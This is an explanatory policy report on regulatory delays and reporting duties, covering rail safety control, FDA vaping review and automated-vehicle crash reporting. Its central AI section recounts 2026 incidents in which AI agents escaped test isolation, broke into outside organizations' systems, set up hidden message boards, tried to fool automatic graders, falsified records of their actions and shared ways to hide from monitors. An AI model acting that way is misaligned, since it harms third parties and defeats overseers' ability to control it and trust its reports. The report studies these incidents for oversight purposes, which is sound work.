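NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2018) testified in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented 22 accidents that had occurred since the 2008 law. Those accidents killed 29 people, 27 of them in the eight crashes below.

| Date | Place | Deaths | What happened |
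|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Red Oak, Iowa | 2 | A coal train hit a standing maintenance train |
| June 2012 | Goodwell, Oklahoma | 3 | Two freight trains collided |
| December 2013 | The Bronx, New York | 4 | A commuter train took a 30 mph curve at 82 mph |
| August 2014 | Hoxie, Arkansas | 2 | Two freight trains collided |
| May 2015 | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 8 | An Amtrak train took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph |
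| June 2016 | Panhandle, Texas | 3 | A freight train passed a stop signal and hit another |
| December 2017 | DuPont, Washington | 3 | An Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve at 78 mph |
| February 2018 | Cayce, South Carolina | 2 | A switch sent an Amtrak train into a parked freight train |

The regulator also lists a welder killed by a train in Estill, South Carolina, in November 2018, according to DiVito's *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (2021). The same list includes a Wyoming collision that killed two people that October, but it doesn't belong there. Investigators traced that crash to failed air brakes, according to RT&S's *NTSB blames Union Pacific for fatal Wyoming train crash*, and PTC was already running on the line.

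The NTSB investigated 154 preventable accidents in all, which killed 305 people, according to *Positive Train Control*, a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center. Subtracting the accidents since the 2008 law gives an earlier rate for comparison, shown in the first row below. The second row comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, and the third from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015).

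| Period | Preventable accidents a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1969 to October 2008 | About 3.3 | About 7 |
| 1987 to 1997 | Not given | 7 |
| 2001 to 2008 | About 3.6 | At least 5 |
| October 2008 to September 2018 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The interval was therefore no worse than the decades before it, and probably better. The old rate would have produced about 33 accidents in those ten years, and chance alone would lead to 22 or fewer only about 3% of the time. Deaths are a less reliable measure, as they were on Britain's railways. The periods that end in 2008 also look worse because they include Chatsworth, but without it the long-run average is still more than six deaths a year.

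These rates are approximate because the NTSB does not investigate every collision and its totals are slightly inconsistent. The Associated Press's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* cites an NTSB list of 298 deaths through May 2015. The later total of 305 is only seven higher, but the crashes at Panhandle, DuPont and Cayce killed eight people. The rates also do not adjust for how far trains traveled.

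Railroads were becoming safer for other reasons. DiVito reports that main-line collisions fell from 244 in 1975 to 79 in 2005 and 19 in 2015, when few lines had PTC. The regulator's head credited better training and certification of engineers and more disciplined operations, among other changes. If the delay made some railroads less careful, the effect was too small to stop that decline.

### Which of those deaths did the delay cause?

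Nineteen of the 27 deaths in the table happened before the original deadline, so the extension had nothing to do with them. The other eight, in the three later crashes, and the death at Estill happened during the extension. If the railroads could have finished on time, the extension permitted those nine deaths. If they could not, the realistic alternative was to stop running trains on unfinished lines, and some passengers would have switched to cars, which are more dangerous.

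The DuPont crash comes closest to being a harm caused by the delay. It happened on the first regular passenger trip over a new route. The local transit agency that owned the track knew the curve was dangerous and was still installing PTC when service began. If the 2015 deadline had stood, opening the line without working PTC would have been illegal. The delay let the agency and Amtrak create a new risk, while at Panhandle it had only let an existing one continue.

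An interim measure should have covered the curve at DuPont. After the Philadelphia crash, Congress required passenger railroads to list every place where the speed limit dropped by more than 20 mph before a curve, bridge or tunnel, and to plan warnings or other safeguards there. But the railroads made their lists before the new route existed, and the regulator did not ask for updates, according to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). Amtrak planned to have crews start calling out the speed restriction several weeks after the line opened.

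At Cayce, the work of complying with the law contributed to the danger. The freight company CSX had switched off the signals partly to prepare for PTC, so trains depended on workers setting each switch correctly by hand. A similar collision in Granger, Wyoming, in 2016 caused one minor injury. Finishing the work sooner would have ended this kind of risk sooner, but the work was necessary on any schedule. Sumwalt's agency wanted trains to slow down at such switches until their crews had checked them. The regulator responded with a draft advisory, which railroads would not have to follow.

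A few accidents instead happened in places the rule did not cover. *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (Sumwalt, 2018) describes two trains that ran into the ends of station tracks in Hoboken and Brooklyn, killing one person and injuring more than 200. The regulator had exempted those terminals from positive train control, partly because the technology was hard to use there.

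### Teenage vaping while product review waited

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes in August 2016. The rule banned sales to anyone under 18 and kept new products off the market until the FDA had reviewed them. The agency had to weigh the chance that a product would help adult smokers quit against the risk that it would attract nonsmokers.

Makers of products already on sale could keep selling them while they prepared applications for review, which were due by August 2018, and then for up to a year while the FDA decided. In May 2017 the agency extended its deadlines by three months. That August it moved the application deadline to August 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as a review took. This was an enforcement gap, unlike the railroads' deadline, because federal law already required the review but the FDA had said it would not act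 against companies that went without it.

The National Youth Tobacco Survey asks US students whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days. Students usually answer in the first half of the year.

| Year | High school | Middle school | What happened to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 13.4% | 3.9% | |
| 2015 | 16.0% | 5.3% | |
| 2016 | 11.3% | 4.3% | Rule took effect in August |
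| 2017 | 11.7% | 3.3% | FDA postponed applications to 2022 in August |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 4.9% | Original application deadline passed in August |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% | Court set a new deadline in July |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.7% | Applications fell due in September |
| 2021 | 11.3% | 2.8% | First authorization in October |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 3.3% | |
| 2023 | 10.0% | 4.6% | |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 3.5% | |

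The survey moved from paper to electronic forms in 2019, and many students answered from home in 2021, so small differences between years mean little. The rise from 2017 to 2019 is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

The postponement came just before the rise, but the original schedule would also have allowed the same products to be sold during both surveys. In spring 2018, the first application deadline would still have been months away. In spring 2019, any company that had applied on time could still have been selling while it waited for a decision. The postponement could have changed the survey results only by keeping companies in business that would have missed the deadline, or by changing how companies behaved before the deadline.

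The more likely cause is Juul, a new, slim device that delivered a lot of nicotine without much harshness. It went on sale in June 2015, with youthful advertising, before the FDA's rule covered e-cigarettes. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that its US sales rose from 2.2 million units in 2016 to 16.2 million in 2017. Because the rule did not yet apply at launch, Juul entered the market without a review, and the FDA's transitional arrangements then allowed it to stay.

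The postponement may still have made companies bolder. A company that expects the FDA to examine its products within a year has a strong reason to keep them away from teenagers, and that reason weakens if the examination is five years off. But the survey can't separate any such effect from that of Juul's popularity, which was already growing when the FDA announced the delay.

England, which limited the nicotine in e-cigarette liquid to about a third of the strength of Juul's original US version, offers a rough comparison. *Prevalence of vaping and smoking among adolescents in Canada, England, and the United States* (Hammond et al., 2019) found that vaping among 16- to 19-year-olds rose sharply in the United States between 2017 and 2018 but barely changed in England. The nicotine limit may have helped, but Juul had only just arrived in England when the 2018 survey took place.

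The clearest harm the postponement permitted came later. Under the original schedule, products without FDA authorization would have had to leave the market by early 2020, unless the agency made exceptions. Nearly one in five high school students was still vaping at that time, and the FDA had not authorized any of the e-cigarettes they used. Some would surely have found illegal products if the FDA had enforced the schedule.

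The FDA's delayed review does not appear to explain the 2019 outbreak of lung injuries among vapers. By February 2020 the CDC had counted 2,807 cases that led to hospitalization or death, including 68 deaths. Researchers found vitamin E acetate, an oil that sellers used to dilute cannabis extracts, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 healthy people. Most patients had used cannabis products, often from friends or illegal dealers. The FDA's review covered nicotine products, so completing it on time would not have stopped the sale of those cannabis cartridges. A minority of patients said they had vaped only nicotine, but there is no good evidence that the delay caused their injuries either.

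### Were the reasons for delay sound?

Railroads had some good reasons for being late. They needed radio frequencies, but some owners would not sell or lease theirs, and lawsuits delayed access to others. Only four major suppliers made proven equipment. Railroads also waited for approval of thousands of trackside antennas, NPR (2016) reported. No railroad could solve these problems alone, and each company's trains had to work with other companies' systems.

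But railroads facing the same deadline made very different progress. By July 2015 Metrolink, whose train had crashed at Chatsworth, had equipped all 109 of its locomotives. New Jersey Transit had finished two of 433. Metro-North, more than a year and a half after its crash in the Bronx, had finished none of 681. Technical obstacles affected some railroads more than others, but it's hard to believe they explain a difference that large.

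Lack of money was part of the reason for the delay. Most commuter railroads depend on public funds, and the regulator asked Congress for $825 million to help them in the 2015 budget, but Congress provided nothing. The large freight railroads had less excuse, although the cost was high for them too. The Congressional Research Service gives estimates of about $14 billion to install PTC and $850 million a year to maintain it, against safety benefits of $90 million a year. Those figures are a serious argument against requiring the system, but a weaker one for missing a deadline once Congress has required it.

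The regulator had settled the technical requirements by January 2010, and its later changes mainly reduced the amount of track that needed PTC, so unfinished rules were not a good excuse for the railroads' delays. The need for testing was a better reason to take more time. After a train collision in China killed 40 people in 2011, investigators found that the railway had not tested its control system enough. A railroad that had installed its equipment and was still testing it had a stronger case for an extension than one that had barely begun.

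The FDA argued that companies needed to know what an application should contain. It had issued only draft guidance in 2016 and did not finalize it until June 2019, ten months after the original deadline. That was a fair reason for a short delay, but the FDA could have set the new deadline a fixed number of months after publishing the guidance instead of choosing 2022. After a court ruled against the postponement, the agency proposed a deadline only ten months away.

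The FDA also worried that companies would withdraw e-cigarettes that were helping adults quit smoking. Cigarettes are much more dangerous, so this was a real drawback of enforcing the rule on time. The argument was stronger in 2017, when teenage vaping had fallen from its 2015 level, than in late 2018, after the survey showed it had nearly doubled. The FDA responded by proposing an earlier deadline for many flavored products, but that deadline was not yet in effect when the court intervened.

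### What stopped the delays from going on longer?

The regulator could not postpone PTC by itself. The House had passed a version of the law that would have let the transport secretary grant extensions, but Congress removed that power before the final vote. The Senate tried to restore it in 2012 and failed. Railroads that wanted more time therefore had to persuade both houses to vote publicly for a delay.

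The railroads won a later deadline in 2015 because so many of them were late. Congress moved it to avoid a possible shutdown of the railroads, according to the SMART Union, which represents rail workers. The regulator could fine a railroad up to $25,000 per violation per day or bar trains from unfinished lines, but it acknowledged that barring trains could disrupt travel and freight. A fixed deadline is hard to enforce if a whole industry misses it and the public can't do without the service.

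The new deadline worked better. To get the extra two years, a railroad had to install all its equipment and acquire its radio frequencies by the end of 2018. Railroads also had to file yearly progress reports for the government to publish, according to the NTSB's report on the Philadelphia crash. These conditions made it possible to tell a railroad that was nearly ready from one that was stalling. PTC covered 37% of the required freight miles in July 2017 and 66% in June 2018. By June 2019 it covered 87% of all required miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019).

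In the same 2008 law, Congress also told the regulator to make railroads assess and reduce their safety risks systematically, but it set no firm date for railroads to comply. The regulator issued a rule for passenger railroads in August 2016 and then kept postponing it, proposing a seventh delay in June 2019. The NTSB had found that the lack of such a program contributed to accidents, but it could only recommend that the regulator stop delaying the rule.

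The EU set the end date of its grace period for AI developers in the AI Act itself, so the Commission could not extend the period alone.

A lawsuit ended the FDA's delay in reviewing e-cigarettes. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued the agency in March 2018. In May 2019, Paul Grimm, a federal judge in Maryland, ruled that the FDA had no authority to suspend a congressionally required review for so many years. In July he ordered companies to apply within ten months, and allowed products with pending applications to stay on sale for no more than a year. The pandemic pushed the application deadline back to September 2020, still almost two years earlier than the FDA had planned.

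The court acted nearly two years after the FDA announced the postponement, and teenage vaping peaked during that time. The ruling probably doesn't explain the later decline in vaping, because students answered the 2020 survey before any applications were due. By then, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, Juul had withdrawn most of its flavors, and the lung injuries had frightened many users. The FDA had also begun to act against flavored cartridges in February 2020, but it largely spared disposable e-cigarettes, so some teenagers switched to those.

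The court's deadline forced companies to apply, but the FDA could not keep up. Companies sought authorization for more than six million products, and the agency had not ruled on several of the biggest brands when the year allowed for review ended in September 2021. It authorized its first e-cigarette that October. It rejected Juul's products in June 2022, suspended the rejection within two weeks, and authorized them in July 2025, ten years after Juul first went on sale.

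## Did the AI incidents of 2026 fall into a gap?

The AI incidents of 2026 fell into different gaps in Europe and California. European law already imposed duties on the developers, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August, after most and perhaps all of the known incidents had happened. California's law was fully in force, but it required companies to report only much more serious harm. The incidents became public within a few weeks of each other, largely because the first one prompted people to look for more.

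### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts on 12 May. OpenAI was training a research model for internal use, and one agent (a copy of the model working on a task by itself) left a note for other agents in a shared software store. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Two weeks later an agent got onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the managers who later ran the security response didn't know that the agents had built a message board.

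On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the software store. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. The company then resumed testing how well its models could hack. The agents had a new message board running by 8 July. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged strange activity in OpenAI's network, where the agents had taken over a research cluster. OpenAI connected its agents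 to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That describes the alert of 19 July, but the alert came eight days after the break-in began and three days after the victim published a notice.

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said publicly that the agents wanted the solutions to their test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the solutions, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grading worked so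 that they could fool it.

The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but their remit mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It left out the warning signs during training, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that groups like METR have to weigh how hard they press a company against the risk of losing access. Outsiders have therefore checked much of what the agents did in July, but the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May.

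### Cases at Anthropic, Meta and a German website

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had left a connection open.

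In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. It worked out that the company was real and carried on. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another organization's systems during a test involving Irregular. Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026). Irregular called the fault the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta said it would publish a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

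On 4 September Reuters revealed another OpenAI case. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout*, by Seetharaman and Satter, describes how agents turned DseWiki, a German website for programmers, into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and mask their behavior. Researchers from an outside group, Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits. Most came in a single week in June, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and activity dropped to zero on 22 June before a last flurry in early July.

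Nolan reports that the activity stopped after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. Nightingale takes this as evidence that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If that is right, some people at OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before the public did. Reuters' sources said only that officials had learned of the case "weeks ago". OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

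### Europe had duties but no enforcement

When the incidents happened, the AI Act already required providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the Commission could not yet fine a company for failing to report.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned about the Hugging Face break-in. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents before they became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

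Both accounts can be true, since members of Parliament may not hear about a private notice to the Commission. OpenAI cannot have given the Commission much warning of its own role, because it identified its agents on 20 July and published the news the next day. Anthropic had six days between finding its incidents and announcing them. The reporting duty may have encouraged these notices before anyone could enforce it, or the companies may just have told the Commission what they were about to make public.

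The timing of the German case is less clear. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents were active before the Commission could enforce the law. But if OpenAI's leaders learned of the case only in August, their duty to report it arose after the Commission gained that power.

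It is also uncertain whether the reporting duty applied to these incidents. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside it. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the duty applies to providers of models already on the market. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

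That argument is weaker for the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 as a preview in June. Sol's agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A regulator could also argue that an experiment is no longer just testing once the model breaks into someone else's computers. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases had raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape from tests. If the exemption does apply, the new enforcement powers have not closed this gap, because the gap is in what the act covers.

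The German case also raises the question of how serious an incident must be to be reportable. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting agents that misbehave without causing measurable harm.

The AI Office may also have too few people to use its powers well. When those powers began, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Its evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That is a large increase for a small team, but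 the new staff can investigate only incidents that a company or outsider has brought to their attention.

### California set the threshold too high

SB 53's rules on incidents cover even models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summer's incidents fell outside the rules because they did not meet the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts in the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

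| Legal wording | Did the Hugging Face break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or injury | No, it injured nobody |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, the harm was far below the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody died or suffered an injury |
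| A model that deceives its developer in order "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Arguable |

The deception in the fourth part must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so this exclusion does not cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes that kind of test.

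The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they assessed. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, not people. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this deception counts as subverting the developer's monitoring.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, decided the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings about falsified records.

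The German case may fit the fourth part better, because those agents shared ways to hide their behavior from human monitors. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that no US transparency law passed so far would cover these events.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. An earlier version of SB 53 would have helped less. According to the California State Assembly, it would have required independent audits only from 2030.

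Officials have used more general powers and public pressure instead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for all its material on how it discovered the intrusion (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026). Two members of Congress asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, but Nolan reports that the company refused to answer. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about the newly revealed activity and the limits on outside auditing. Injured companies may also be able to sue. None of this replaces a duty to report, because officials can ask about an incident only after they have reason to suspect it.

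### The complaint about missing risk ratings

The Midas Project has made a separate complaint that California law clearly does cover. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

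OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. But the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had just illustrated.

The complaint looks plausible on the public record. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and, when it releases a new model, to summarize the assessments it carried out under that framework. OpenAI could argue that its older tests covered the same risks, but that defense would fail for loss of control if OpenAI never assessed that risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

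If either complaint is right, OpenAI broke a law that the attorney general could already enforce. Enforcement over the missing ratings would then depend on California's willingness to act, whereas the break-ins exposed limits in the law itself.

| Case | Gap in Europe | Gap in California |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Enforcement gap, possibly also a scope gap | Probably a scope gap, because the harm was too small |
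| Anthropic's three break-ins | Enforcement gap, possibly also a scope gap | Scope gap |
| Meta's break-in | Enforcement gap if it happened before 2 August, possibly also a scope gap | Scope gap |
| German website | Enforcement gap while the agents were active, possibly also a scope gap | Probably a scope gap |
| Missing risk ratings | Not part of the complaint | None, because the state can already seek penalties |

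No US federal law required the companies to disclose the four agent cases, so all four fell into a no-rule gap at the federal level.

### Was there a cluster?

The cases became public within about seven weeks, but they happened over a longer period.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July |
| German website | May to early July | 4 September |
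| Hugging Face | July, after warning signs in May | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Meta | By early August | 5 August |

The first disclosure explains much of this rush. Anthropic began searching because of OpenAI's announcement, and Nightingale found the German case in late August while looking for agents acting without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that by 9 September researchers had found more websites where OpenAI's agents seemed to have acted without permission. Detection and disclosure both rose sharply, so more incidents would have come to light even if incidents had not become more frequent. KQED noted in July that a developer that has disclosed no incidents may still have had some.

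Anthropic's three break-ins and Meta's one also came from the same fault in tests involving the same contractor, so they are closer to one accident with four victims than to four separate accidents. A Poisson calculation, which assumes independent events, would make them look more surprising than they are.

Public incident databases are a poor guide to whether AI incidents became more common. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs an online AI incident monitor with AI-written summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the German case to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the German case with the Hugging Face break-in. A yearly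 total based on these entries would count one event several times, sometimes in the wrong year.

The definition of an incident makes an even larger difference. METR had documented 44 incidents by late August, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's count included agents that acted against their users' intentions or faked results, even if they never left a test environment. Mission Local reports that California's law covered none of the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

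More capable models probably explain part of the rise. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to its internal model and found that unauthorized communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their environment both became more common as training went on. Better detection cannot easily explain that trend, because OpenAI analyzed the whole run afterwards. But this evidence comes from one training run, and greater capability does not always mean worse behavior. Of the three Claude models that broke into real systems, only the newest stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents.

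The known cases arose while companies were training or testing their models, so wider use by customers explains little, and the relevant exposure is the amount of training and testing. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has added more since. Six of 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that runs many more tests should expect more incidents even if each test is no riskier. Anthropic published only a total, not the monthly figures that could show whether the rate had changed.

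The dates of the laws do not allow a clean comparison either. Most or all of the incidents fell within Europe's grace period, but agents also became much more capable during that time. Comparing these incidents with those under full enforcement will require several years of records, and changes in the models could still distort the result.

### Did a withdrawn promise cause any of the incidents?

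No public evidence ties any of these incidents to a withdrawn promise. The timing is most suggestive for Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and whose earliest break-in followed in April. But that promise covered training and releasing models that had outgrown their safeguards, while the break-ins happened because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. Keeping the promise would have prevented them only if it had already forced Anthropic to stop work on those models, and nobody has shown that it would have.

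OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped an earlier commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access. An outsider watching the company's training runs might have noticed the message board in May, but the old commitment was too general to guarantee that kind of access.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the victims of Anthropic's and Meta's models all resulted from safety testing. Developers test whether a model can hack to learn which safeguards it needs, and OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of the usual protections to measure their models' full ability. A company that abandoned such tests would have had fewer of these incidents but would also have known less about what its models could do. Counting incidents without counting tests could therefore make a careless developer look safe.

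The lack of a legal duty to report near misses may have mattered more than any withdrawn promise. An OpenAI team saw the agents' unauthorized activity in late May. If a law had required the company to report it within 15 days, the limit California sets for critical incidents, an authority would have known by about mid-June, nearly four weeks before the break-in. Questions from that authority might have led OpenAI's managers to find out what one of their own teams already knew.

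The authority might also have missed the report's significance, as OpenAI's own managers did. Whether the report arrived in time would have depended on when the 15 days began. OpenAI did not open a formal security incident until 5 July. If the period had started then, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

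## Can temporary reporting duties keep oversight in place?

Temporary reporting duties can keep a regulator informed while permanent rules are unfinished, and an agency that already has the legal power can impose one quickly. The US imposed one on pipeline companies 20 days after a major cyberattack. But reports make firms answerable only if someone can act on them. Temporary duties for pipelines and automated vehicles have also lasted for years while regulators worked on permanent ones.

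### What a reporting duty needs

The wording of a reporting duty can decide whether a report arrives in time to be useful, as it would have in OpenAI's case. Five parts matter most:

- The trigger is the event that obliges a firm to report. If it requires grave harm, as California's does for AI, near misses go unreported. If it depends on what the firm happens to notice, the firm may gain by not looking.
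- The deadline sets how soon the report is due. A short one preserves evidence but produces more mistakes, so firms also need a duty to correct and update what they send.
- The recipient needs enough staff to read the reports and the legal power to do something about them.
- The penalty has to make silence more expensive than disclosure, and it has to cover incomplete reports as well as missing ones.
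- Protection for sensitive details, such as trade secrets and security flaws, makes firms more willing to be candid. Too much of it keeps the public from learning anything.

### Automated vehicles before the reporting order

In September 2017 the US Department of Transportation invited companies testing automated vehicles to publish a "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment" covering 12 subjects, including cybersecurity and crash protection. Companies could ignore the invitation, and the department did not grade the assessments it received.

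On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software failed to predict her path, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had not published a safety assessment. NTSB investigators later learned that Uber's cars had been in 37 other crashes while driving themselves over the previous 18 months, none of which federal rules had required Uber to report. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, so most may have revealed little about its software.

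The NTSB recommended in 2019 that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them. NHTSA instead ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems, more than three years after Herzberg's death. Until then, it had heard about these crashes haphazardly, from journalists, the police or the companies. Manufacturers already sent it some quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, but these did not identify which vehicles had automated systems.

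### The crash reporting order

NHTSA needed no new law or lengthy rulemaking to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), because Congress had already authorized the agency to demand reports from any company. NHTSA served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order binds only the companies it names, so NHTSA has to add new ones as they enter the market.

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Starting in June 2025, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the requirements.

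| Type of crash | Deadline under the 2023 version | Deadline under the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to a hospital, or a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| An air bag deploys, but none of the above | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, automated driving | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, driver assistance | Five days | No report |
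| Less serious, automated driving | Following month | Following month, but not for some minor crashes |

Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, mostly those in which another vehicle hit the automated one and caused no more than $1,000 of damage. They also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. That is a good reason for a longer deadline. NHTSA also expected to hear about the most notable crashes sooner, because most companies contact it directly. But this contact is voluntary, and companies with something to hide are the most likely to stop making it.

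The reporting duty takes fairly little time. NHTSA estimates that about 110 companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on it, or roughly 175 hours each, down from 31,319 hours for the whole industry under the earlier version.

Between mid-June and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By July 2026, the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The recalls are the best evidence that the reporting order changed what companies did, though NHTSA might have found some of those defects anyway through complaints or press reports.

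The order's weakest part is its trigger, because a company has to report only crashes it has "notice" of. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so even an unverified allegation in a news story counts, but a company does not have to look for crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the data collection system to send crash data.

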